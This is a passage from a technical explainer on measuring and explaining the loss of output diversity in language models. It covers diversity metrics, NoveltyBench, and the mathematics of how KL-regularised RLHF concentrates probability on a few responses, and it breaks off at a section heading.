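The *mean distance* averages the difference over all pairs. Five jokes make ten pairs, of which three contain two knock-knock jokes and seven do not, so the mean distance is 0.7. Researchers usually compute distances from *sentence embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The distance is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists.

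The *Vendi score* is an effective number: how many completely different, equally common items would be as varied as this set. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ items. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

Eigenvalues describe how a table's content divides among independent directions. When the classes have nothing in common, the non-zero eigenvalues are the classes' shares of the set, here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The jokes therefore score $\exp(0.95)$, or about 2.6. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score runs from 1 when all items are identical to $n$ when all $n$ items are completely different.

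| Sizes of the classes | Number of classes | Mean distance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 98, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.04 | 1.1 |

The class count is the same for the first and last rows, although someone who asked the last model for a joke would almost always get the same one. The weakness of mean distance is that it flattens out as the number of kinds grows. Two random draws differ 50% of the time with two equally common kinds of joke, 75% with four and 87.5% with eight, while the effective number doubles at each step.

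Mean distance can also be the same for two sets when one contains more combinations of features. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with coloured shapes, where sharing only a shape or only a colour counts as a similarity of 0.5. A set that is half red circles and half blue squares has a mean distance of 0.5, and so does a set with equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and about 2.8 for the second.

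The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the choice of formula. Embeddings of real responses rarely give a similarity of 0, because two responses to one prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas were different. If the different jokes had a similarity of 0.7 instead of 0, their mean distance would drop from 0.7 to 0.21 and their effective number from 2.6 to about 1.7.

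This matters for the "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues' (2025) name for the similarity they reported between outputs, both within one language model and across different ones. They treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas also passed that threshold. Jiang's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the data contain real repetition, but less than a count of pairs above 0.8 would indicate.

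The count also depends on what the researcher counts. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when they counted every comparison in every response, but 1.9 among responses that gave only one, because much of the variety came from a few models that listed several options. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) similarly reports 12.0, 8.0 or 6.0 effective designs for the same set of 73 websites, depending on the measure.

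These numbers don't show what a model could write if asked often enough. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found novel ones among many repetitive ones, which is why its title describes the models as lazy rather than incapable. The numbers also don't show that a model is less varied than people. A large group of human writers might also compare time to a river, a metaphor that goes back to Heraclitus.

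### Asking people which responses differ

NoveltyBench is meant to measure useful variety directly, and it includes a human comparison. It contains 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and used GPT-4o to select the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

The researchers then labelled 1,100 pairs of responses as functionally equivalent or not. They trained a small language model on 1,000 of these labels to classify new pairs, and tested it on the remaining 100. The paper gives the model's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix.

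To score a model, they sample ten responses to a prompt. The classifier compares each new response with a random member of every existing class, and the response joins the first class it matches or starts a new one. The number of classes at the end is the *distinct* score. Errors probably push scores towards the middle, because wrongly separating two responses adds a class to a repetitive set, while wrongly matching them hides a new idea in a varied set. The procedure also assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, which need not be true of people's judgements.

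A model could get a high distinct score by writing ten kinds of nonsense. A second score, *utility*, therefore combines variety with quality:

$$\mathrm{utility}_k = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1} \, d_i \, u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of response $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $d_i$ is 1 if the response starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an old one. The *patience* $p$ is the chance that the user asks for another response after reading one. The researchers set it at 0.8. At a patience of 0, only the first response counts.

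Suppose all five jokes have a quality of 8. If the three different jokes come before the repeats, the utility is 5.8. If they come first, third and last, it is 4.9. Five versions of one joke would score 2.4. The quality score comes from a reward model, so it has the weaknesses of any single preference score.

Among the 20 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest distinct score, at 1.76 out of 10, and GPT-4o scored 2.88. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the highest, at 6.74, but its utility was only 2.81 because many of its responses were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility, at 4.63. A model that repeated one perfect response ten times would have a utility of 2.24. Larger models in a family were usually less varied, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a distinct score of 3.20, compared with 2.49 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

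Eight of the researchers also answered all 100 handwritten prompts. As a group, they gave more distinct answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 2.0 Pro gave in eight attempts. This compares eight people with one model asked eight times, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one person asked eight times for the best car would probably repeat the same answer too. Telling the models to be original helped only a little. When each model could see its earlier answers and had to give a different one, all three roughly matched the human group, so the models had the alternatives available.

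The NoveltyBench website lists every distinct score exactly one point higher than the paper does. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a December 2025 re-run from a UK government collection of model tests, supports the paper's scores. It gave GPT-4o mini 2.62, compared with 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the website.

Newer models do not seem much more varied. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition of equivalence to 1,000 new questions, using a language model to sort the responses. GPT-6-Sol averaged 3.67 distinct answers per ten responses, and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 2.30. These numbers are not strictly comparable with the older ones. But *MemBubble* kept only questions that had drawn varied answers from a model in a trial run, so scores this low are more surprising.

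### People do not always agree on what differs

A difference that matters in one task may be irrelevant in another. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight types, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. For a mathematics problem, the meaningful difference is in the method of solution, since the answer should stay the same. For creative writing it might be in plot, genre or tone, and for advice it is in the point of view. For a question with one right answer, no difference is desirable.

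The test of the scheme used 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses. Eleven people who had not seen the scheme judged whether the two responses in each pair differed meaningfully. The majority's judgements had a correlation of 0.60 with NoveltyBench's classifier, 0.78 with embedding distance, and 0.90 to 0.94 with language models that had the relevant definition in their instructions. NoveltyBench's classifier did worst, at 0.13, on questions like "Name one Spanish-speaking country", where two nearly identical sentences can give different correct answers. Each type of task had only 15 pairs, so the results for single types are rough.

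People agreed 99% of the time about whether such factual answers differed, but only 74% of the time about creative writing. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with less agreement about genre, tone and style than about quality. So people agree least about what counts as different in creative writing, where variety seems most useful.

This disagreement may not be error. A reader of detective fiction may find ten country-house murder stories different from one another, while someone else finds them all alike. NoveltyBench's labels came from its own researchers, and the classifier learned from those labels one notion of difference for all users. That could lose the same kind of information as a pooled preference score does.

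### Exploration needs variety and a way to choose

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* for seeking good outputs of every kind. Their reasons for wanting this variety are exploration, personalisation and fairness. Each reason calls for a different kind of variety.

Exploration means trying many approaches to find a good one. A search that keeps only the best candidate so far can get stuck improving a mediocre idea. If each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, while ten copies of the same attempt still have a 30% chance.

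Karouzos and colleagues' results on school mathematics problems show both the benefit of diverse outputs and its limit. Models trained only with reinforcement learning solved 49% to 61% of the problems on a single attempt, but solved 94% to 97% at least once in sixteen attempts. A model with fuller post-training already solved 93% on a single attempt, so more attempts could add little.

Exploration therefore requires different approaches to the same prompt, but ten different arithmetic mistakes are no use, so Karouzos and colleagues measure the variety of correct outputs separately. Someone or something must also choose the best attempt. A program can check answers in mathematics, and a novelist can choose from ten opening lines. Without that step, the user gets a random attempt. The final output need not vary, since an engineer who has tested forty designs may want only the best one.

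### Personalisation needs steerability

Ding and colleagues' second reason is to serve individuals rather than the average person. Random variation does this poorly. Suppose 60% of users want short answers, 40% want long ones, and each user sees one response. The table shows the chance that users get the length they want.

| How the model behaves | Users who want short | Users who want long | All users |
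|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Short 60% of the time, at random | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Whichever length the user asks for | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Varying answers at random, in exact proportion to the population's preferences, suits fewer people than always giving the majority's choice. It gives some of the minority the length they prefer, which may be worth the loss, but it also gives many people in both groups the wrong length. The steerable model suits everyone, although it may give any one user the same answer every time. Sorensen and colleagues accordingly list customisation as a use of steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts personalisation under the same heading.

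Variety helps more when users can choose. If the random model shows each user two responses, the share of people who see the length they want rises from 52% to 76%. Showing everyone one short and one long response would suit all of them. This is a reason to search for one good output of each kind rather than rely on random sampling, which produces such a pair only by chance.

When it is unclear what the user wants, a model can request clarification, offer several options in one response, or infer the user's preference from earlier conversations. The last approach can wrongly narrow the range of answers. Tan and colleagues tested five systems that store or retrieve users' past conversations, using preferences from real chats and new questions on related subjects. In their example, the user prefers Python for small cloud programs, so a test question might ask which programming language to use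 for a different job. Memory reduced the number of distinct answers by 25% on average, and the share of questions for which all ten responses were equivalent rose from about 6% to about 34%.

The researchers chose questions that did not clearly call for the stored preference, so this is evidence that models apply memory too widely, not that all personalisation reduces variety. Giving a model the full conversation history, without a memory system to condense it, barely changed variety on average. Still, responses can vary more between users while each user sees a narrower range.

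Steering also has dangers. Someone has to decide which viewpoints a model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels encourage stereotypes. A model that writes "as a Muslim" or "as a farmer" may hide the disagreements among Muslims or among farmers.

### Fairness needs variety of a particular kind

Ding and colleagues' third reason for seeking diversity is to offset biases in areas such as gender and ethnicity. This requires variety in the biased attribute itself. A hundred pictures of doctors can differ in lighting, pose and background, and so get a high score for general diversity, even if every doctor is a white man. Friedman and Dieng separate variety in socially relevant attributes from variety in arbitrary ones. Their score can measure either, but only if the user supplies a similarity function that registers the right attribute.

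Fairness also requires a target. The doctors might reflect today's medical profession, the general population or an even split, and measuring diversity does not settle which to use. More variety can even be wrong, as when a picture of a particular historical event shows people who could not have been there. Random variation is again a weak remedy when the unfairness lies in what a user is told, as with the chatbot that stopped mentioning Pell Grants, because a poorer student needs that information every time.

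### When variety does harm

If a question has one correct answer, two different answers mean that at least one is wrong. Jain and colleagues found that general methods for increasing diversity produced about two different answers to such questions in five responses. Their own method first identifies the type of task, then prompts for the kind of variety that suits it. With this method, the three commercial models they tested kept to one answer. But those models identified the type correctly about 85% of the time, and smaller open models only about half the time.

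Training for variety raises the same problem. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes building a separate classifier to judge differences between mathematical answers, because NoveltyBench's classifier covered only tasks without checkable answers.

Reliability can matter even where several answers are defensible. A patient who asks twice about the same symptoms should not get opposite advice, and a company that builds software on a model needs to know how that model will behave. Zhang and colleagues name healthcare and legal assistance as areas that need consistency, but do not settle how much variety users want in other areas.

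Even rare variation can be dangerous when some outputs are harmful. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and complies otherwise, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of success. Copying the public's opinions has a related flaw, because a common view can be harmful. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to a range of reasonable answers. This protects users from the worst outputs but gives whoever sets the range a lot of power. Overton pluralism has the same difficulty, and if the range is too wide, the model treats a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one.

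Variety need not lower quality much. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a reward model. With measures designed for each task, the trade-off was negligible for GPT-4o but more noticeable for open models. Part of the apparent loss of quality may therefore come from a score that penalises unusual responses.

Variety can help even when each person sees only one response, a benefit that the table of short and long answers doesn't show. Suppose a thousand students each ask for an essay topic and all get the same good one. No student has reason to complain, but their teachers will read a thousand similar essays. A model that always recommends one car or one side of an argument can likewise influence a whole population in one direction. Zhang and colleagues weigh this risk against the benefits of consistency. Random variation reduces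 the risk but gives some people their second choice.

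## Why maximising one score concentrates the outputs

If a thousand students ask a model for an essay topic and one topic scores higher than every other, the model gets the highest average score only by suggesting that topic to all of them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how small the advantage can be. When 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, an accurate reward model scores it slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the average score without any penalty gives that response every time.

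The KL penalty is meant to limit this concentration. The exact solution of the penalised objective, which DPO also starts from, shows how much variety the penalty preserves.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ drops out of the notation. The objective is the average, over the policy's responses, of $r(y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$. Dividing by $\beta$ does not change which policy is best, and gives

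$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\big) - \log \pi(y)\Big].$$

The product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy cannot change $Z$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to copying a fixed target determined by the reference model, the scores and $\beta$. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that this holds only if training includes the penalty, which many runs with verifiable rewards leave out.

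Suppose a model can open a story in three ways:

| Opening | Reference | Score | Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.0 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 30% | 1.1 | 33.3% | 60.7% | 100.0% |
| C | 20% | 0.8 | 16.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The policy barely changes under a strong penalty, but under a weak one it outputs B almost every time, even though B scores only a tenth of a point higher than A.

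For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels, leaving

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base most of their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this equation. The log-odds of one response over another equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in their scores divided by $\beta$.

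The strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the scores as well as on $\beta$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of 0.1 may give a strong penalty in one project and a weak one in another. Some papers also define $\beta$ the other way round, with $e^{\beta r}$ in the target, so that a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

### Small gaps in score, large gaps in probability

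Bradley-Terry scores do have a fixed scale: if a share $p$ of raters prefers A to B, the gap between the two scores is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. When the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the best policy's odds are therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Slocum and colleagues derive this result and report that developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At these values, training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. An 80/20 preference means odds of 4 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ these become $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one.

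| Raters who prefer A | A's share, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

Few pairs of real responses divide raters evenly enough for both to keep at least a tenth of the probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, the split can be no more lopsided than about 55.5 to 44.5, and at $\beta = 0.01$, no more than about 50.5 to 49.5.

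Having more options does not prevent this concentration. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the scores reproduce these shares and the reference model is neutral, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ recommends the minimum wage about 99.996% of the time. The same can happen to vocabulary, where a slight preference among raters for one of two synonyms can make the other nearly disappear.

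Outside the Bradley-Terry setting, the probability ratio between two responses can be even larger. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a score gap of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The higher-scoring response then becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits.

The sharpening is also much of what makes the method useful. If 80% of raters notice that a response contains a false statement and 20% miss it, a policy that matched the raters would write the false statement one time in five. But the same exponent applies to facts and to matters of taste, because an 80/20 split gives a gap of 1.39 in the single score in both cases.

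### Equally good responses keep their old odds

When two responses have the same score, the last term of the equation is zero for any $\beta$. If the reference model gives one of them nine times as often as the other, so does the best policy. The split stays 90/10 at every strength of penalty, so lowering $\beta$ does not increase the rarer response's share.

Ties are normal with verifiable rewards, because every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates 9% of the time and with a classical proof 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy uses coordinates about 90% of the time and the classical proof about 10%. The classical proof is ten times as common as before because the wrong answers have gone, but a user who asks a few times will probably still not see it.

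GX-Chen and colleagues' title is therefore a little strong for equally good answers. The objective leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model, so the result looks collapsed if that model already made one answer much more likely than the others.

A higher score can make up for a low starting probability. The two responses in the 90/10 split become equally likely if the rarer one scores higher by $\beta \ln 9$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is 0.22 points, the gap that a 55.5/44.5 preference produces. The common response dominates if the lead is smaller than this, but the rare one soon takes over as the lead grows. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two good regions, scoring 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference model favoured the lower-scoring one. They predicted that the trained model would switch to favouring the higher-scoring region when $\beta$ fell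 to about 0.132, and the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10. Both kinds of response remain common only when $\beta$ is near the switching point, which differs for each pair of responses.

### Preference collapse and the reference model

Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a trained model practically ignores a minority's preference. They trace it to the reference model and argue that even a perfect reward model would not prevent it. They set $\beta$ to 1, so the scores are not magnified, and the best policy's odds are then the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If 80% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives B 99 times as often as A, the best policy gives A only about 4% of the time, so in this case the majority's preference is the one practically ignored.

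The researchers tested whether reference models are this lopsided by drawing two random responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing their probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect length is the reason. A response's probability is the product of one factor per token (a word or piece of a word), so it shrinks exponentially as the response gets longer.

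This comparison exaggerates the problem, because it concerns exact strings of text. A long answer is improbable as a string even if the model often says the same thing in other words. What matters for variety is the probability of a whole kind of answer $K$, summed over all its wordings:

$$\pi^*(K) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(K) \times \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y \in K\big].$$

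A kind of answer can come to dominate because its best examples score highest, even if its average score is no higher. Its new probability is proportional to its reference probability times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its wordings, and this average depends mostly on the best wordings. Suppose every detective story scores 0, while half of the love stories score 0.3 and half score −0.3. Both genres have an average score of 0, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 10 for love stories and 1 for detective stories.

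### Three diagnoses from one formula

Xiao and colleagues, Slocum and colleagues, and GX-Chen and colleagues all start from the same optimum, yet they blame different things.

Xiao and colleagues blame the use of a reference model itself. They want the policy to give each response as often as the reward model's preferences imply. The standard objective achieves this only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives every sensible response equal probability, which no language model does. They accept that a different $\beta$ can be useful when the reward model has overfitted its data, because $\beta$ can then correct the scale of the scores.

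Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for doing two jobs with one setting. They split it into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big].$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The other term rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model learn more from the scores also lowers the reward for variety. The paper's remedy, like those in the other two papers, changes the objective.

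Removing the KL penalty would reduce diversity further, since the best policy would then give only the top-scoring response. The penalty is the only part of the objective that favours variety, and it is weak at the usual settings. Their summary, that KL regularisation causes the loss of diversity, is therefore easy to misread.

According to GX-Chen and colleagues, collapse happens when training correctly solves the problem the developer has set. They do not single out one ingredient, since the scores, the reference model and $\beta$ jointly define that problem.

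The three papers also disagree about what a good policy would do. For the 80/20 preference, Xiao and colleagues would have the policy give the two responses 80% and 20% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues treat this as one end of a range of choices. GX-Chen and colleagues would make all responses above a quality threshold equally likely, which means 50/50 if both pass. Neither rule is right in every case. If the minority response is a factual error, it should never appear, and a threshold excludes it only if the error lowers its score enough.

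### Raters who favour familiar text

So far the scores could have been a perfect record of what people value. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they are not, and that part of the collapse comes from the preference data. Psychologists have long found that people like things better when they have met them before, and judge text that is easy to read to be truer. If raters share this tendency, they will favour the more conventional of two equally good responses. The researchers call this *typicality bias* and model it as

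$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how useful the response really is, $\epsilon$ is noise and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, since a model that has learned to predict a vast amount of text gives high probability to typical text.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they found that raters tended to judge the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the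 difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

A second test used five smaller base models with no preference training, and 2,500 pairs of responses from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the test did not control for quality, and good writing may be more predictable than bad writing. In one of the datasets, the judgements also came from GPT-4 rather than people.

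The HelpSteer test has a milder version of the same problem. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a rater who prefers the clearer one is not biased. Some of the 0.57 may therefore reflect a sensible preference that coincides with a preference for typical text.

If the bias is real, it changes what happens to equally good responses. Putting the biased score into the optimum gives

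$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ magnifies the reference model's odds between two equally useful responses. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ would be 6.7, and a 90/10 split would become odds of more than two million to one.

That number is far too high for all but very short responses. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token. For a 200-token response, the corresponding $\alpha$ is 200 times smaller, so $\gamma$ is about 1.03 and the 90/10 split becomes roughly 90.5/9.5.

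The bias can still have a large effect, because long responses often differ enormously in total probability. The measured effect on raters is a safer starting point. In the Llama test, a lead of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.42. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy raises that factor to the tenth power, $1.42^{10}$, or about 33. A bias that barely shows in any single judgement could make a conventional joke about 33 times as common, relative to an odd one, as its quality alone would justify.

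*Verbalized Sampling* presents typicality bias as a fundamental cause of collapse, but collapse can happen without it because any small gap in scores is enough. Random gaps would favour a conventional response on one prompt and an unusual one on the next, whereas typicality bias always pushes towards what the model already tended to write. Hiring more raters with the same tendency would not remove the bias.

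### A millionth is not variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict the argument above. It proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, then so does the best policy, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero.

The proof is correct, but its definition of collapse is narrow. In the 80/20 example at $\beta = 0.1$, the minority response has a probability of about one in a million. A user would have to sample roughly 700,000 responses for an even chance of seeing it, so in practice they could not distinguish this policy from one that had lost the response altogether. The effective number of responses is 1.00001, compared with 2 for an even split.

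A stronger penalty preserves more of the reference model's variety, but also more of its bad answers, because it favours responses that were common in the reference model regardless of their quality. Suppose the reference model gives good answers 10% of the time and they score one point higher than bad ones. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy gives good answers 99.96% of the time, and at $\beta = 1$ only 23%. GX-Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulations with 100 possible outputs, where strong penalties spread the policy over more of the good outputs but also left more probability on the bad ones.

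### Would another divergence help?

The usual penalty averages the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the *policy's* responses. A response that the policy has stopped giving drops out of the average, so abandoning it adds little to the penalty. The *forward* KL divergence instead averages $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$ over the *reference model's* responses, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of them approaches zero. Li et al. (2026) argue on these grounds in *The Choice of Divergence* that the usual penalty actively narrows a model, and that forward KL and similar measures keep its range of solutions broad. They report gains from such measures in mathematics and database queries.

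GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from a different problem. If someone has to fit a single bell curve to data with two peaks, the usual KL divergence picks one peak and forward KL straddles both. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks, so either divergence can lead to a varied policy or a concentrated one. They derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty,

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

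where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest score that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

With an 80/20 preference, equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, this formula gives the minority response a probability of about 3.5%, compared with a millionth under the usual penalty. For a 55/45 preference, the split is 81/19 instead of 88/12. Forward KL therefore leaves more probability to lower-scoring responses, as Li et al. would expect. But two responses with the same score still keep their reference odds, so the 90/10 split remains. Xiao and colleagues likewise find that the reference model's bias persists under a family of divergences.

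Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, some implementations of it may have estimated forward KL by accident.

Another option is to reward entropy directly. If $\eta$ is the strength of this bonus, the optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, e^{r/(\beta+\eta)}$. With $\eta$ equal to $\beta$, a 90/10 split in the reference model between two equally scored responses becomes 75/25, whereas changing $\beta$ alone would leave it at 90/10. The scores still enter through an exponential, however, so with a small bonus, small differences in score affect the output probabilities nearly as much as before. Slocum and colleagues note that the entropy bonuses usually used in reinforcement learning are orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they consider.

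### Training can go further than the optimum

All these numbers describe a perfectly trained policy. Real training stops well short of that, so it moves the policy towards odds of a million to one without reaching them. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but say it cannot remove it because the target itself is biased.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that an unfinished run can produce less varied outputs than the theory predicts, although one would expect more variety from a run that stops between the reference model and the optimum. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. The optimum keeps the starting model's odds between the two answers. Yet across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled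 on 1, which the starting model favoured. The optimum also favours 1, so it cannot explain why some runs settled on 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. They study a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the gradient of the average reward in tiny steps. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its *advantage*, meaning its reward minus the current average, they prove that

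$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

An outcome's probability multiplies its advantage because the policy learns only from the outcomes it produces. If two outcomes earn the same reward but one comes up twice as often, that one gets twice as much reinforcement and then comes up even more often.

Suppose A and B are both correct and start at 30% and 20%, with wrong answers making up the other half. Under the equation, by the time training has cut wrong answers to 1%, the split between A and B has moved from 60/40 to roughly 83/17. This shift does not increase the average reward.

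The researchers also trained a policy on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy that chose evenly among the 42 paths would reach the first destination 83% of the time. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. Language has the same structure, since one joke may have many more natural wordings than another.

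The theorem does not fully support the conclusion Sinha and colleagues draw, that collapse is inevitable as long as the objective is expected reward and that a KL penalty merely opposes it. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy does not change. Two correct answers grow further apart in probability only while the policy still produces wrong answers, and more slowly as those become rarer. The result also depends on the update rule. Under the *natural* gradient, a standard alternative, each outcome's log-probability changes at a rate set by its advantage alone, so equally rewarded outcomes keep their odds. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the best policy then preserves the reference policy's odds between equally rewarded outcomes.

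With a small $\beta$, though, the pull back towards those odds is weak, and with no penalty it disappears. If two answers are tied for the highest score, a policy that always gives one of them scores exactly as well as a policy that alternates. Chance can then decide which answer the policy settles on, because it learns from a limited number of samples and a run of 2s makes 2 more likely in the next batch. Once an answer stops appearing in the samples, training cannot reinforce it. This would explain why some runs settled on the less likely number, even without biased raters or any difference in score.

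## How much diversity post-training removes, and at which stage

The formula for the best policy describes perfect training on a known objective. Real post-training has several stages and depends on the examples that developers choose. To see how much variety post-training removes, researchers sample responses from one model after each stage, starting with the *base model*, which has only learned to predict text.

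In an early comparison, Kirk and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF against fine-tuning on example answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), they found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both within and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference for instruction-following. This comparison does not show how much variety the fine-tuning had already removed.

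### One base model, three lines of training

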